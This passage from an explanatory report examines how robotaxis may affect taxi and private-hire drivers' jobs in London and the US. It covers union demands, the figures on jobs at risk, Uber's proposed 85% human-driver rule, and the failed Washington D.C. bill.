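Public opinion makes it somewhat easier for Khan to refuse. In a YouGov survey of 1,053 Londoners that the committee commissioned in June, 42% opposed robotaxi services and 29% supported them. Respondents worried mainly about safety and technical failure, so, as in San Francisco, the drivers' allies may lose interest if the cars prove safe.

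### The GMB conference

GMB, one of Britain's largest unions, has represented Uber drivers under an agreement with the company since 2021. Delegates at its conference in Blackpool on 8 June 2026 heard that robotaxis put more than 300,000 private-hire drivers' jobs at risk, according to the Morning Star's *More than 300,000 jobs at risk from robotaxis launching this summer*. Wayve confirmed the same day that it would carry paying passengers that summer.

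Ali Haydor, a private-hire driver and delegate from the union's southern region, said app companies present driverless taxis as progress, "but progress for whom?" He expected the technology to keep developing and did not oppose it in itself, but said workers should not "carry all the risks while companies take all the rewards". He was criticising gig-economy firms in general, a group that includes Uber but fits Waymo only loosely, because Waymo has no gig drivers in London.

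The delegates agreed to ask the government for a law protecting taxi and private-hire drivers from both job losses and falling earnings. Drivers who spend longer waiting between trips can lose a good part of their income while remaining licensed, logged in and employed according to official statistics, so a law covering only job losses would not protect them.

They also backed a fund for workers displaced by automated vehicles, funded by a levy on the operators. The levy resembles the per-ride fee that Atlanta's drivers proposed, although GMB wants a national fund and the Morning Star gives no rate. At £1 a ride, 15 cars giving 24 rides a day would raise about £130,000 a year, but the levy would raise nothing until the cars entered service. GMB London's *TfL urged to ensure London drivers are 'not left behind'*, from October, calls on TfL and the Department for Transport to begin planning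 the transition before deployment. Any retraining before then would need an advance from the operators or money from another source.

The third demand was a legal right to consultation when an employer wants to transfer tasks from workers to automatic processes. The obvious company to apply this to would be Uber. The Labour MP Clive Efford had already complained in Parliament in April that it was not consulting its drivers, according to TaxiPoint's *Driverless Uber rollout sparks MP concern over worker consultation*. The Supreme Court called Uber's drivers "workers", not employees, so the right would have to cover both groups to include them. Waymo would have nobody to consult, because the drivers it competes with work for other companies, so a duty on Uber alone would leave much of the threat to drivers' income unaddressed.

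### Where the 300,000 comes from

TaxiPoint has reported that England has well over 300,000 licensed taxi and private-hire drivers "whose jobs could be at risk". The Independent Workers' Union of Great Britain (IWGB), which organises private-hire drivers, uses the same number in *Sadiq Khan, Say NO to driverless cars* (2026), but describes it as the number of drivers working in the UK, 100,000 of them in London. The figure is almost certainly a count of everyone who holds a licence. GB News' *London watchdog investigates robotaxi plans amid public safety concerns* gives more than 380,000 for taxi and private-hire drivers across the UK.

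London has nearly 15,000 black-cab drivers and 105,000 private-hire drivers, according to The Irish Times' *Robotaxis are coming for important jobs and immigrants will bear the brunt* (2026). The London Assembly has said that these drivers make up about a third of the country's total, which would put that total at around 360,000.

"At risk" fairly describes a whole occupation that a new technology might replace, but it is misleading in a headline about a service launching "this summer" with at most 15 cars. Haydor was more careful, saying robotaxis could push "thousands" into unemployment.

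At the rates used for Las Vegas, one robotaxi does the work of about 2.1 full-time drivers. Replacing 300,000 full-time drivers would therefore take about 143,000 robotaxis, and replacing London's 105,000 private-hire drivers would take 50,000. Waymo's American fleet had about 4,000 cars. Many licensed drivers work part-time, so the numbers needed would be lower, but still far more than any company has announced for Britain.

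Drivers could lose income much sooner than that. Suppose Uber's 45,000 London drivers average 40 trips a week each, or 1.8 million in total. About 1,100 driverless cars could then take a tenth of those trips. Most drivers would probably keep working for less money, at least for a while, so 4,500 jobs would not disappear overnight. A fleet of 1,100 is therefore a more useful warning sign for drivers with car loans.

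The London Assembly's call for evidence (2026) lists a January Telegraph article headed "A million job losses" among its sources. A million is more than twice the number of taxi and private-hire drivers in the UK, so the figure must include other people who drive for a living, such as lorry and van drivers. It can't be compared directly with GMB's smaller figure.

### Black-cab drivers have more to lose and more protection

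London's two groups of drivers compete with each other, and robotaxis would affect them differently.

| | Black-cab drivers | Private-hire drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Licensed in London | Nearly 15,000 | About 105,000 |
| Training | The Knowledge, which usually takes three or four years | Shorter tests of English, safety rules and map reading |
| How they find passengers | In the street, at taxi ranks and through apps | Advance bookings only |
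| Fares | A meter, at rates set by TfL | A price from the app or booking office |
| Vehicle | A purpose-built, wheelchair-accessible cab | Usually an ordinary car |

Private-hire drivers are more exposed to competition from robotaxis at first than black-cab drivers are, because all their trips are booked and the companies planning robotaxis for London also intend to take bookings through apps. A robotaxi could in principle take any of those trips. A black-cab driver waiting outside Paddington station can still pick up someone who doesn't want to open an app. But many black-cab drivers also take jobs through Freenow, the app on which Lyft and Baidu plan to offer their self-driving cars.

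Black cabs also have an advantage with wheelchair users. Russell notes that the self-driving cars on trial are not wheelchair accessible, and the companies want to run them without anyone to help older or disabled passengers get in. GMB similarly says that disabled passengers often rely on its private-hire members for assistance and reassurance. But an ordinary private-hire car often can't take a passenger who needs to stay in a wheelchair. On wheelchair access, the law protects black-cab drivers better than their competitors. That protection would weaken if TfL consented only to accessible robotaxis, which disabled passengers have good reason to want.

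Airport work may last longer for both groups of drivers. *Waymo takes autonomous taxis off US motorways* (Robinson, 2026) reported that Waymo temporarily took its cars off motorways across the United States in November 2026. The usual fast route from central London to Heathrow is the M4, so a robotaxi with the same restriction would need a slower route, and many passengers with a flight to catch would choose a driver.

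A black-cab driver loses much more by leaving the trade than a private-hire driver does. A new electric cab costs well over £60,000, and few people outside the trade have any use for one, while a private-hire driver can keep an ordinary car for family use or sell it to anyone. A black-cab driver who leaves also can't recover the years spent on the Knowledge. Black-cab drivers have already been through one such change, in the mid-2010s, when Uber was growing quickly. London had about 25,000 of them at the time.

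Someone starting the Knowledge now probably faces the riskiest decision. They would qualify around 2030, after years of unpaid study, and would then need two decades of fares to get the full benefit of the qualification. A black-cab driver in their sixties may well retire before robotaxis become common. Robotaxis could therefore reduce the number of people starting the Knowledge long before any cab driver loses a trip to one.

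### What other drivers' groups demanded

The loudest protest came from private-hire drivers. On 24 June they disrupted a City Hall hearing where Waymo and Wayve were giving evidence, according to TaxiPoint's *Private hire drivers HALT London Assembly meeting in protest*. They were protesting against the planned introduction of driverless services in general, but Uber was indirectly involved as a backer of Wayve. TaxiPoint puts Uber's backing at more than £1 billion.

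In July, the App Drivers and Couriers Union (ADCU), whose founders brought the Supreme Court case against Uber, asked Burnham to pause the plans as one of his first acts as prime minister. The Morning Star's *Taxi drivers' union calls on Burnham to halt driverless car trials* reports that the union warned of tens of thousands of lost jobs and wanted a legally enforceable "just transition". Its general secretary, Cristina-Georgiana Ioanitescu, said drivers' livelihoods should not be sacrificed for "Silicon Valley technology companies". Uber and Waymo fit that description, but the software in Uber's London cars is British.

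Ioanitescu also wanted independent evidence that a self-driving car is "demonstrably safer than a professional human driver" before it carries passengers. This test is stricter than the one planned in British law, which uses a competent human driver as the standard, and it is a fairer comparison for this trade. The American insurers' study would not meet the union's test because it compared Waymo's cars with drivers in general.

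The IWGB asks Khan and TfL's commissioner, Andy Lord, to refuse driverless cars altogether. On jobs, it objects that Uber has committed £10 billion to driverless cars while drivers often earn less than the minimum wage after costs. Most of its safety examples concern Waymo, but it also cites the death of Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian killed by an Uber test car in Arizona in 2018. Uber later sold the test programme, and neither Wayve nor Nuro uses its software, so the death is better evidence about Uber's past management than about its current cars.

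Almost 5,000 people signed a petition on the campaign site Organise asking Khan to pause permits until TfL publishes a framework on safety and employment, with input from licensed drivers. Organise's *Stop the robotaxi rollout for good* is less consistent than the union campaigns, because its template letter asks Khan to stop the cars "for good" and then lists conditions under which they could go ahead. The conditions are probably more useful to drivers, since TfL is already drafting guidance for applicants and could include a specific request about employment.

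Some of the unions' demands would also be easier to reverse than others. Khan and Lord can refuse consent now, as the IWGB wants, but a later mayor could reverse the decision, or Parliament could change who decides. GMB's levy and consultation right would need new legislation, which takes longer but would be harder to undo. Elly Baker, Labour's transport spokesperson on the Assembly, has left both options open. She wants more protection for livelihoods and said politicians "must not be afraid to say no to robocabs".

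### Thousands of new jobs, and for whom

Ministers have responded mainly by pointing to the jobs that driverless cars could create. EconoTimes reported a Department for Transport forecast that the pilot could be worth billions of pounds to the economy and support thousands of jobs by 2035. Heidi Alexander, the transport minister, has put the number at 38,000 by the middle of the next decade, according to Christian Wolmar's *London is the big test for driverless cars* (2026). Wolmar, a transport journalist and longtime sceptic about driverless cars, objects that Alexander did not explain where the jobs would come from and that the estimate is hard to reconcile with the thousands of driving jobs that would disappear.

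Wolmar is right that 38,000 is the number of new jobs, not the net gain. The UK has 380,000 licensed drivers, so the new jobs would offset the losses only if robotaxis displaced no more than a tenth of those drivers. Even then, many of the new jobs might be in engineering, which a private-hire driver in Newham can't easily move into. Baker has asked for a transparent assessment of job losses, which would make it possible to compare them with the jobs created.

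TaxiPoint reports that robotaxi developers often argue the cars will spread gradually and create technical and operational work, while taxi and private-hire representatives doubt that drivers will have enough time or enough jobs to move into. The developers are probably right that the cars will spread gradually in London in the near future, since the launch there is already late. In its September plan for London, Waymo said it was "ready to work with London to earn its consent", which gives TfL an opening to ask what the company would do for drivers. Uber says more generally that a hybrid network will keep needing people.

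London might get roughly 12,000 depot jobs for its 105,000 private-hire drivers if 50,000 robotaxis did all the drivers' work and depots employed 70 people for every 300 cars, as the American depots do. Khan has asked an independent taskforce on AI and jobs, chaired by Martha Lane-Fox, to consider what happens to the other drivers, according to TaxiPoint.

The London Assembly is also asking whether London should use the technology for private taxis at all. In *Research required on other uses for autonomous vehicle technology* (2026), published on 3 December, it called on Khan and TfL to study a model led by public transport. Self-driving buses could take fewer trips from private-hire drivers than a large robotaxi fleet would, but they would raise the same argument about London's bus drivers.

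## Uber asks lawmakers to require human drivers

In May 2026, while drivers in several American cities were campaigning for caps and fees, Uber published a policy paper, *Unlocking the Promise of Autonomy* (2026), that conceded much of their case. "We owe people the truth," the company wrote. It said robotaxis could mean less work for many drivers in the long run, and that the new jobs in maintenance, fleet management and remote operation were "unlikely to absorb the majority of affected drivers". Waymo's co-chief executive, by contrast, has insisted that its technology isn't taking human work.

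Uber also lobbied that year in New Jersey and Washington, D.C. for a law requiring any company that offers robotaxi rides to run a hybrid network, with human drivers on the same app. The rule would be a serious obstacle for Waymo but very little burden for Uber.

### What Uber conceded in May

According to the paper, one robotaxi in California does the work of about four drivers. At 24 rides a day, a robotaxi replaces only about 2.1 full-time drivers, but most of Uber's drivers are part-time. Uber doesn't show its calculation, but its ratio implies that each of the four gives about 42 rides a week, which takes roughly 21 hours at two rides an hour. If California's app drivers average 6.5 hours a week, as the BRG figures suggest, a robotaxi does the work of about 13 of them, and the same loss of work is spread across more people.

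Uber used California to argue for hybrid networks, which combine robotaxis and human drivers. It said drivers' utilisation and hourly earnings had fallen in 2025 in San Francisco and Los Angeles, where riders book Waymo's cars in Waymo's app. It said trips were up and earnings had "stayed consistent" in Austin, Atlanta and Phoenix, where Uber's app offered both robotaxis and human drivers.

Gridwise's data support only half of this. In the year to July 2025, utilisation fell in the two Californian cities but not in Austin or Phoenix. But hourly pay fell in all four cities, and it fell more in Austin than in Los Angeles. Phoenix is also a poor example of a hybrid network, because Waymo ran its own app there. Ride AI, a weekly newsletter on transport technology, reports that Waymo's partnership with Uber in Phoenix quietly ended in May, the month Uber published the paper.

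Uber proposed a slow transition for drivers. A company with no drivers has to own enough cars for its busiest hours, while a hybrid network can start with fewer cars and use human drivers when demand rises. Uber also said it would support independent research on how robotaxis affect drivers in each market. It called for structured ways for drivers to give feedback, and wanted governments and worker representatives to help rethink drivers' protections. In the paper, Uber doesn't commit any money to displaced drivers or guarantee anyone a level of work or pay.

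Uber wrote that where the law ties drivers' benefits to fares, robotaxi companies may expand first in the places where drivers cost most, so rules meant to protect workers could speed up their replacement. Companies do have that incentive. If a robotaxi ride costs $14 to provide, replacing a driver who gets $17 saves $3, while replacing one who gets $12 loses money. But drivers have reason to be wary of this argument, because Uber pays them too and could use the same reasoning against almost any increase in their pay.

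Uber acknowledged that robotaxis can add to congestion. Human drivers tend to log off when there is little work, but it can be profitable to keep a robotaxi circling as long as the likely fares cover its running costs. On safety, Uber cited fleet-wide outages in San Francisco and the Chinese city of Wuhan, and added that a one-in-a-million problem happens several times a day on a network with tens of millions of daily trips. Uber sees human drivers as part of the answer to both problems, since they go home when demand drops and can keep working when robotaxis have to stop.

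Uber had a practical reason to raise these subjects. Axios' *Uber tries a different playbook with robotaxi policy push* quotes Harry Hartfield, Uber's director of autonomous vehicle policy, as saying that robotaxis would not succeed in places like Chicago, Boston or New York City "if we are not engaging on what we know are the tough issues". Legislation had by then stalled in at least eight states, including New York. In July, Axios' *Robotaxi growth meets a regulatory maze* (2026) listed Illinois among the states where bills had failed and reported that union leaders were blocking legislation in many states. Uber needs new laws in some of the country's largest ride-hail markets, and it is unlikely to get them while organised labour is united against them.

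### What an 85% rule would do

The Financial Times reported in early September that Uber had joined unions in trying to limit the rollout of robotaxis. *Uber tries to slow driverless cars by siding with union* (Sellers, 2026) describes that report in detail in a human resources magazine. The most specific proposal had been public since July, when Wired obtained language that an Uber lobbyist had circulated in New Jersey. It would require human drivers to complete at least 85% of rides for three years on any platform that also offered driverless rides, according to eWeek's *Uber and Waymo Push Competing Visions for Federal Robotaxi Rules* (2026).

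That leaves 15 robotaxi rides in every 100, so the number of human-driven rides needed for each robotaxi ride is

85 ÷ 15 ≈ 5.7

To operate one robotaxi that gives 24 rides a day, or 168 a week, the platform would need about 950 human-driven rides a week, the work of 12 full-time drivers.

Waymo has no human drivers, so its own app could not offer driverless rides in the state. To run 100 robotaxis there, it would have to recruit about 1,200 full-time drivers, or several thousand part-time ones, and find passengers for all of them. The alternative, as The Rideshare Guy pointed out about Uber's similar campaign in Washington, would be to put its cars on a competitor's app, such as Uber's. The rule would not give Uber a monopoly, because Lyft would also qualify and already offers Waymo's cars in Nashville.

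The 15% limit leaves Uber plenty of room to add robotaxis, which provided less than 0.5% of its trips in 2026. Even the roughly 120,000 vehicles for which Uber has commitments would provide 7% or 8% of its current trips worldwide.

The share in one state could be higher, but Uber would have some choice over where to use its allowance. Suppose it provides a million rides a week in New Jersey, a quarter of them in Newark, Jersey City and Hoboken. If the rule counted rides across the whole state, Uber could put all 150,000 permitted robotaxi rides into those three cities. Robotaxis would then provide 60% of Uber's rides there, and the rule would do little to protect drivers in those cities even though Uber was complying with it.

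The proposal also counts rides rather than fares. If 15 robotaxi rides cost $30 each and 85 human-driven rides cost $15 each, robotaxis provide 15% of the rides but take 26% of the fares. There is a realistic risk of such a gap, because the simulation by Castro and his co-authors suggests that a platform that has already paid for its robotaxis will give them the good trips.

In March 2026, an earlier New Jersey bill would have required a human driver in every self-driving vehicle for three years, according to New Jersey 101.5, a local radio station. Waymo warned that this could delay its service until 2028. Complying would have been expensive, but Waymo could have opened its own app under that bill. Under Uber's proposed wording, Waymo could not open its own app even with a person in every robotaxi, unless those rides counted as human-driven.

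### How far the unions trust Uber

Uber's president, Andrew Macdonald, has acknowledged that the campaign looks odd. In its early years, Uber fought regulators and drivers' organisations. Macdonald wrote on LinkedIn in May that the result was "a corporate crisis that damaged trust for years" and that the "experience changed us". Uber has since made dozens of agreements with labour groups.

Ariella Steinhorn, who started working for Uber in 2014, doesn't believe in the change. In *Uber's About-Face*, Steinhorn (2026) says she thinks Uber is buying time to catch up with Waymo. She recalls that the company gave staff phones with fake names so they could order Lyfts, learn how Lyft paid its drivers, and recruit them. Her memories are better evidence about the old company than about the present one, but they help explain why drivers' groups are cautious. Stenlund (2026) reports in *Ubers helomvändning*,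 written for the Swedish business site Realtid, that Uber's long disputes over pay, benefits and drivers' legal status have also left a good deal of mistrust.

Manny Pastreich is president of 32BJ SEIU, a service workers' union based in New York. He told the Financial Times that Uber and labour had occasionally been on the same side, and that the pressure had helped delay the next stages of the robotaxi rollout. He also made clear that the union wasn't counting on Uber's support to last. That caution seems right. A delay helps drivers just as much whatever Uber's reasons for wanting it, but Uber will stop asking for one once its own robotaxis are ready to expand.

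Some of the union's members drive for extra money. Velazquez (2026) spoke to Helen Raynor, a security worker in Washington who drives for Uber and Lyft when her family of five needs the money, for example to buy more food. Uber's paper calls this kind of work a safety net. The 85% rule would leave rides for people like Raynor, but it would not require Uber to keep accepting occasional drivers, and the company had already slowed recruitment in Atlanta and Austin.

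Other unions opposed robotaxi legislation without adopting Uber's alternative. Bill Davis, president of Teamsters Local 639, called the Washington bill another example of "Big Tech companies trying to steamroll cities into changing laws".

Waymo says a hybrid-network law is unnecessary because its cars already operate alongside human-driven ride-hail services in several cities. It opposes requiring any one model, though it doesn't object to hybrid networks themselves.

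Waymo is right about riders' choice, at least for now. Javi Correoso, who leads Uber's American policy team, told the D.C. Council in May that consumers should have a right to "take an Uber that's driven by a human", according to The Next Web's *Uber lost the self-driving race. Now it wants to write the rules*. Anyone in San Francisco can already do that by opening Uber's app instead of Waymo's. Riders would lose that choice only if so many drivers quit that Uber could no longer offer reliable service.

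Uber's argument about coverage is better. It says it serves about 8,000 American cities that robotaxis probably won't be able to serve in the foreseeable future. It also says that in the Bay Area, robotaxis had reached wealthy parts of San Francisco but not Oakland. If robotaxis take the profitable trips in city centres, drivers may have too little work left to stay available elsewhere. But requiring a minimum share of human-driven rides wouldn't oblige anyone to serve Oakland. A law would have to set standards for waiting times or service in each neighbourhood to do that.

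One former Uber executive was blunter than anyone who spoke on the record, telling the Financial Times, "For AVs to scale, drivers have to lose." Drivers' share of trips does have to fall, but their total number of trips can still rise if the market grows fast enough. The executive's point also applies to Uber, which is trying to scale robotaxis too.

### Protecting drivers or protecting the app

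For now, Uber and its drivers share an interest. More than 99% of Uber's trips still depend on a human driver, so when Waymo takes a passenger from one of them, Uber loses its platform fee too. Uber can therefore want to protect both its drivers' work and its own role as the intermediary between riders and cars.

Those interests will diverge as Uber adds robotaxis. It has committed more than $10 billion to buying vehicles and taking stakes in self-driving companies. S&P Global (2026) expects that owning robotaxis will free Uber from paying a large share of its ride revenue to drivers. Having committed this much, Uber will eventually want to use robotaxis for more of the trips that people now drive.

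The design of the New Jersey proposal fits the commercial motive better. Its three years of protection for drivers would end around 2030 if the pilot began in 2027. That is well before drivers would need it most, since Khosrowshahi doesn't expect robots to make most of Uber's trips for at least 15 years. But three years would be very useful to Uber, because the Lucid robotaxi is not due to carry the public until 2027 and a delay would give Uber's partners time to catch up with Waymo.

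Robotaxis would also be unlikely to pass 15% of New Jersey's rides in three years without a limit. YipitData estimates that they had about 15% of ride-hail bookings by value in San Francisco in 2026, after roughly three years of paid driverless service across the city. A whole state, with suburbs and small towns, would probably take longer. New Jersey might well not need a law just to keep people driving 85% of its rides until 2030. The proposal matters because it applies to each platform separately, which shuts out a company that has only robotaxis.

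If Waymo responded by putting the same number of cars on Uber, drivers could lose as many trips as they would to Waymo's own app. The main difference is that Uber would earn a fee on those rides and decide when to send a robotaxi. It could also decide how to divide its 15% allowance among robotaxi companies, including partners it has invested in, such as Lucid.

Uber's chief product officer, Sachin Kansal, described a similar role for the company when he told TechCrunch that Uber is "not in the race" to develop self-driving software and is "laying down the race tracks" for several developers. Greg Rogers, who runs a think tank called the Innovation Majority Institute, calls the hybrid rule an attempt at "regulatory capture", meaning that Uber would use regulation to charge others for access to the market. That description fits the 85% proposal quite well. A looser rule that let robotaxi companies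 comply by working with any local taxi firm would be harder to criticise that way.

Drivers could also lose from weaker competition. In San Francisco, where Waymo competes with Uber through its own app, the typical platform fee fell by $1.46 a trip in two years. Waymo may not be the only cause, but Uber would have less reason to accept such a cut if Waymo had to sell rides through Uber's app. However, Waymo does not yet compete for trips in New Jersey. If it stayed away for three years because of the rule, drivers there would benefit more than they would from a lower platform fee.

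Some critics saw hypocrisy in Uber's corporate job cuts. Uber announced that it would cut about 3,300 jobs in the same week that the Financial Times described its campaign for drivers. It also launched its London service with Wayve that week. Gunn (2026), in *Uber to lay off 3,300 employees as competition with robotaxis grow*, puts the cuts at nearly 10% of Uber's workforce, excluding drivers. Tech Brew's *Uber’s long road to robotaxis* discussed the cuts alongside the $10 billion for robotaxis and the new alliance with drivers' unions.

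The cuts are weak evidence about Uber's plans for drivers. Uber said they were meant to reduce layers of management, and a company can have too many managers and still need all its drivers. Its spending on drivers would be a better test. One per cent of its robotaxi commitment would be $100 million, five times the fund that Waymo has offered for displaced drivers. Uber could also promise, without waiting for a law, to keep 85% of the rides on its app for human drivers until 2030, which would cost it almost nothing on its present numbers.

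### Washington's bill fails

Washington, D.C., allows companies to test self-driving cars only with an operator aboard. In May 2026 Charles Allen, who chairs the council's transport committee, introduced a bill to permit driverless commercial services. Uber argued that the bill would give Waymo a de facto monopoly. Waymo supported the bill and said it was ready to hire hundreds of local workers.

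The monopoly argument had some merit against the first version of the bill, because a small company would have struggled to pay its fees. *Hearing on D.C. Autonomous Vehicle Bill Highlights Benefits and Concerns* (Fischer and Reinstein, 2026) lists a $1 million application fee, a $5 million permit fee and a ban on paid rides until 2028. At the hearing on 13 July, unions and drivers warned of job losses among the District's roughly 35,000 gig workers.

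Allen published a revised bill in November. Rogers supplies most of the details of what changed:

| | Bill introduced in May | Revised bill, November |
|---|---|---|
| Application fee | $1 million | $15,000 |
| Permit fee | $5 million | $750 per vehicle |
| Charge per mile | 15 cents | 7.5 cents |
| Fleet cap | 200 vehicles, which officials could raise | 200 per operator and 800 citywide, which only a new law could raise |
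| Share of revenue for drivers' retraining | Half, for education and workforce programmes | A quarter after costs, for the first three years |
| Drivers' right to organise | No | Yes |

The smaller fees would have made it easier for Waymo's competitors to enter, but would also have raised less money for drivers. Each Waymo ride in California involves a little over eight miles of driving, counting empty miles. At that rate, the bill's first version would have raised about 61 cents a ride for workforce programmes, close to the bottom of the range Atlanta's drivers requested. The revised bill would have raised about 15 cents. If all 800 cars were as busy as Waymo's Californian fleet, the revised bill would have raised a little over $1 million a year, or roughly $640 for each full-time driver's worth of lost work.

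The right to organise could have been worth much more. Federal law generally gives ride-hail drivers no right to bargain collectively because they are independent contractors. Rogers says no other city had tried to combine that right with permission for robotaxis. His summary of the revised bill doesn't mention a hybrid-network rule, so Uber apparently hadn't persuaded Allen to include one.

The bill already faced political opposition. In October Janeese Lewis George, a council member who was expected to become the next mayor, called it "irresponsible" to rush to legalise self-driving cars when AI threatened so many jobs, according to *JLG* (Prince Of Petworth, 2026), a post on the local blog PoPville. The committee voted the bill down on 12 November, according to *Legislation to bring autonomous vehicles to DC fails* (Bash, 2026), a report by the local television station Fox 5. *Amid Questions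 About Workforce Development, Autonomous Vehicle Legislation Fails in Committee* (Collins, 2026) describes job losses and public safety as central to the debate. Uber's opposition may have helped defeat the bill, but unions and drivers also objected strongly.

The result protects Washington's drivers from driverless competition for longer than a hybrid rule would have, because no company can now offer driverless rides. The immediate gain is small because Rogers estimated that paid services would probably not have started before 2028 even if the council had passed the bill. Drivers also lost a chance to win bargaining rights. Uber can't run driverless cars in the city either, but it keeps Waymo out and avoids negotiating with a drivers' union there.

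### New Jersey remains undecided

New Jersey's pending bill, S1677, did not include Uber's 85% language when eWeek described it in July. The bill would require 50,000 miles of supervised testing in the state before a company could offer driverless rides. It would also require cameras and two other kinds of sensor, which would exclude Tesla's camera-only robotaxis (Popa, 2026, *New Jersey's robotaxi bill could ban Tesla over lidar*). Uber's Gravity has cameras, radar and lidar, so it should meet the sensor requirement. Waymo's cars generally would too, so the requirement would not keep out Uber's main rival.

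Ride AI expected a vote later in the year, but there were no reports of one by early December. Uber had also asked for a hybrid-network rule in Nevada, which approved robotaxi permits in August without publishing such a condition.

Congress could limit what states can require. In February, Waymo and Tesla asked a Senate committee for national rules, and senators disagreed about how much power to leave to the states. Federal regulators normally oversee vehicle design and safety, while states and cities regulate commercial ride-hailing. A hybrid-network rule would apply more to the ride-hailing business than to the car, so a federal law on vehicle safety might leave it in place, but a broader law could override it.
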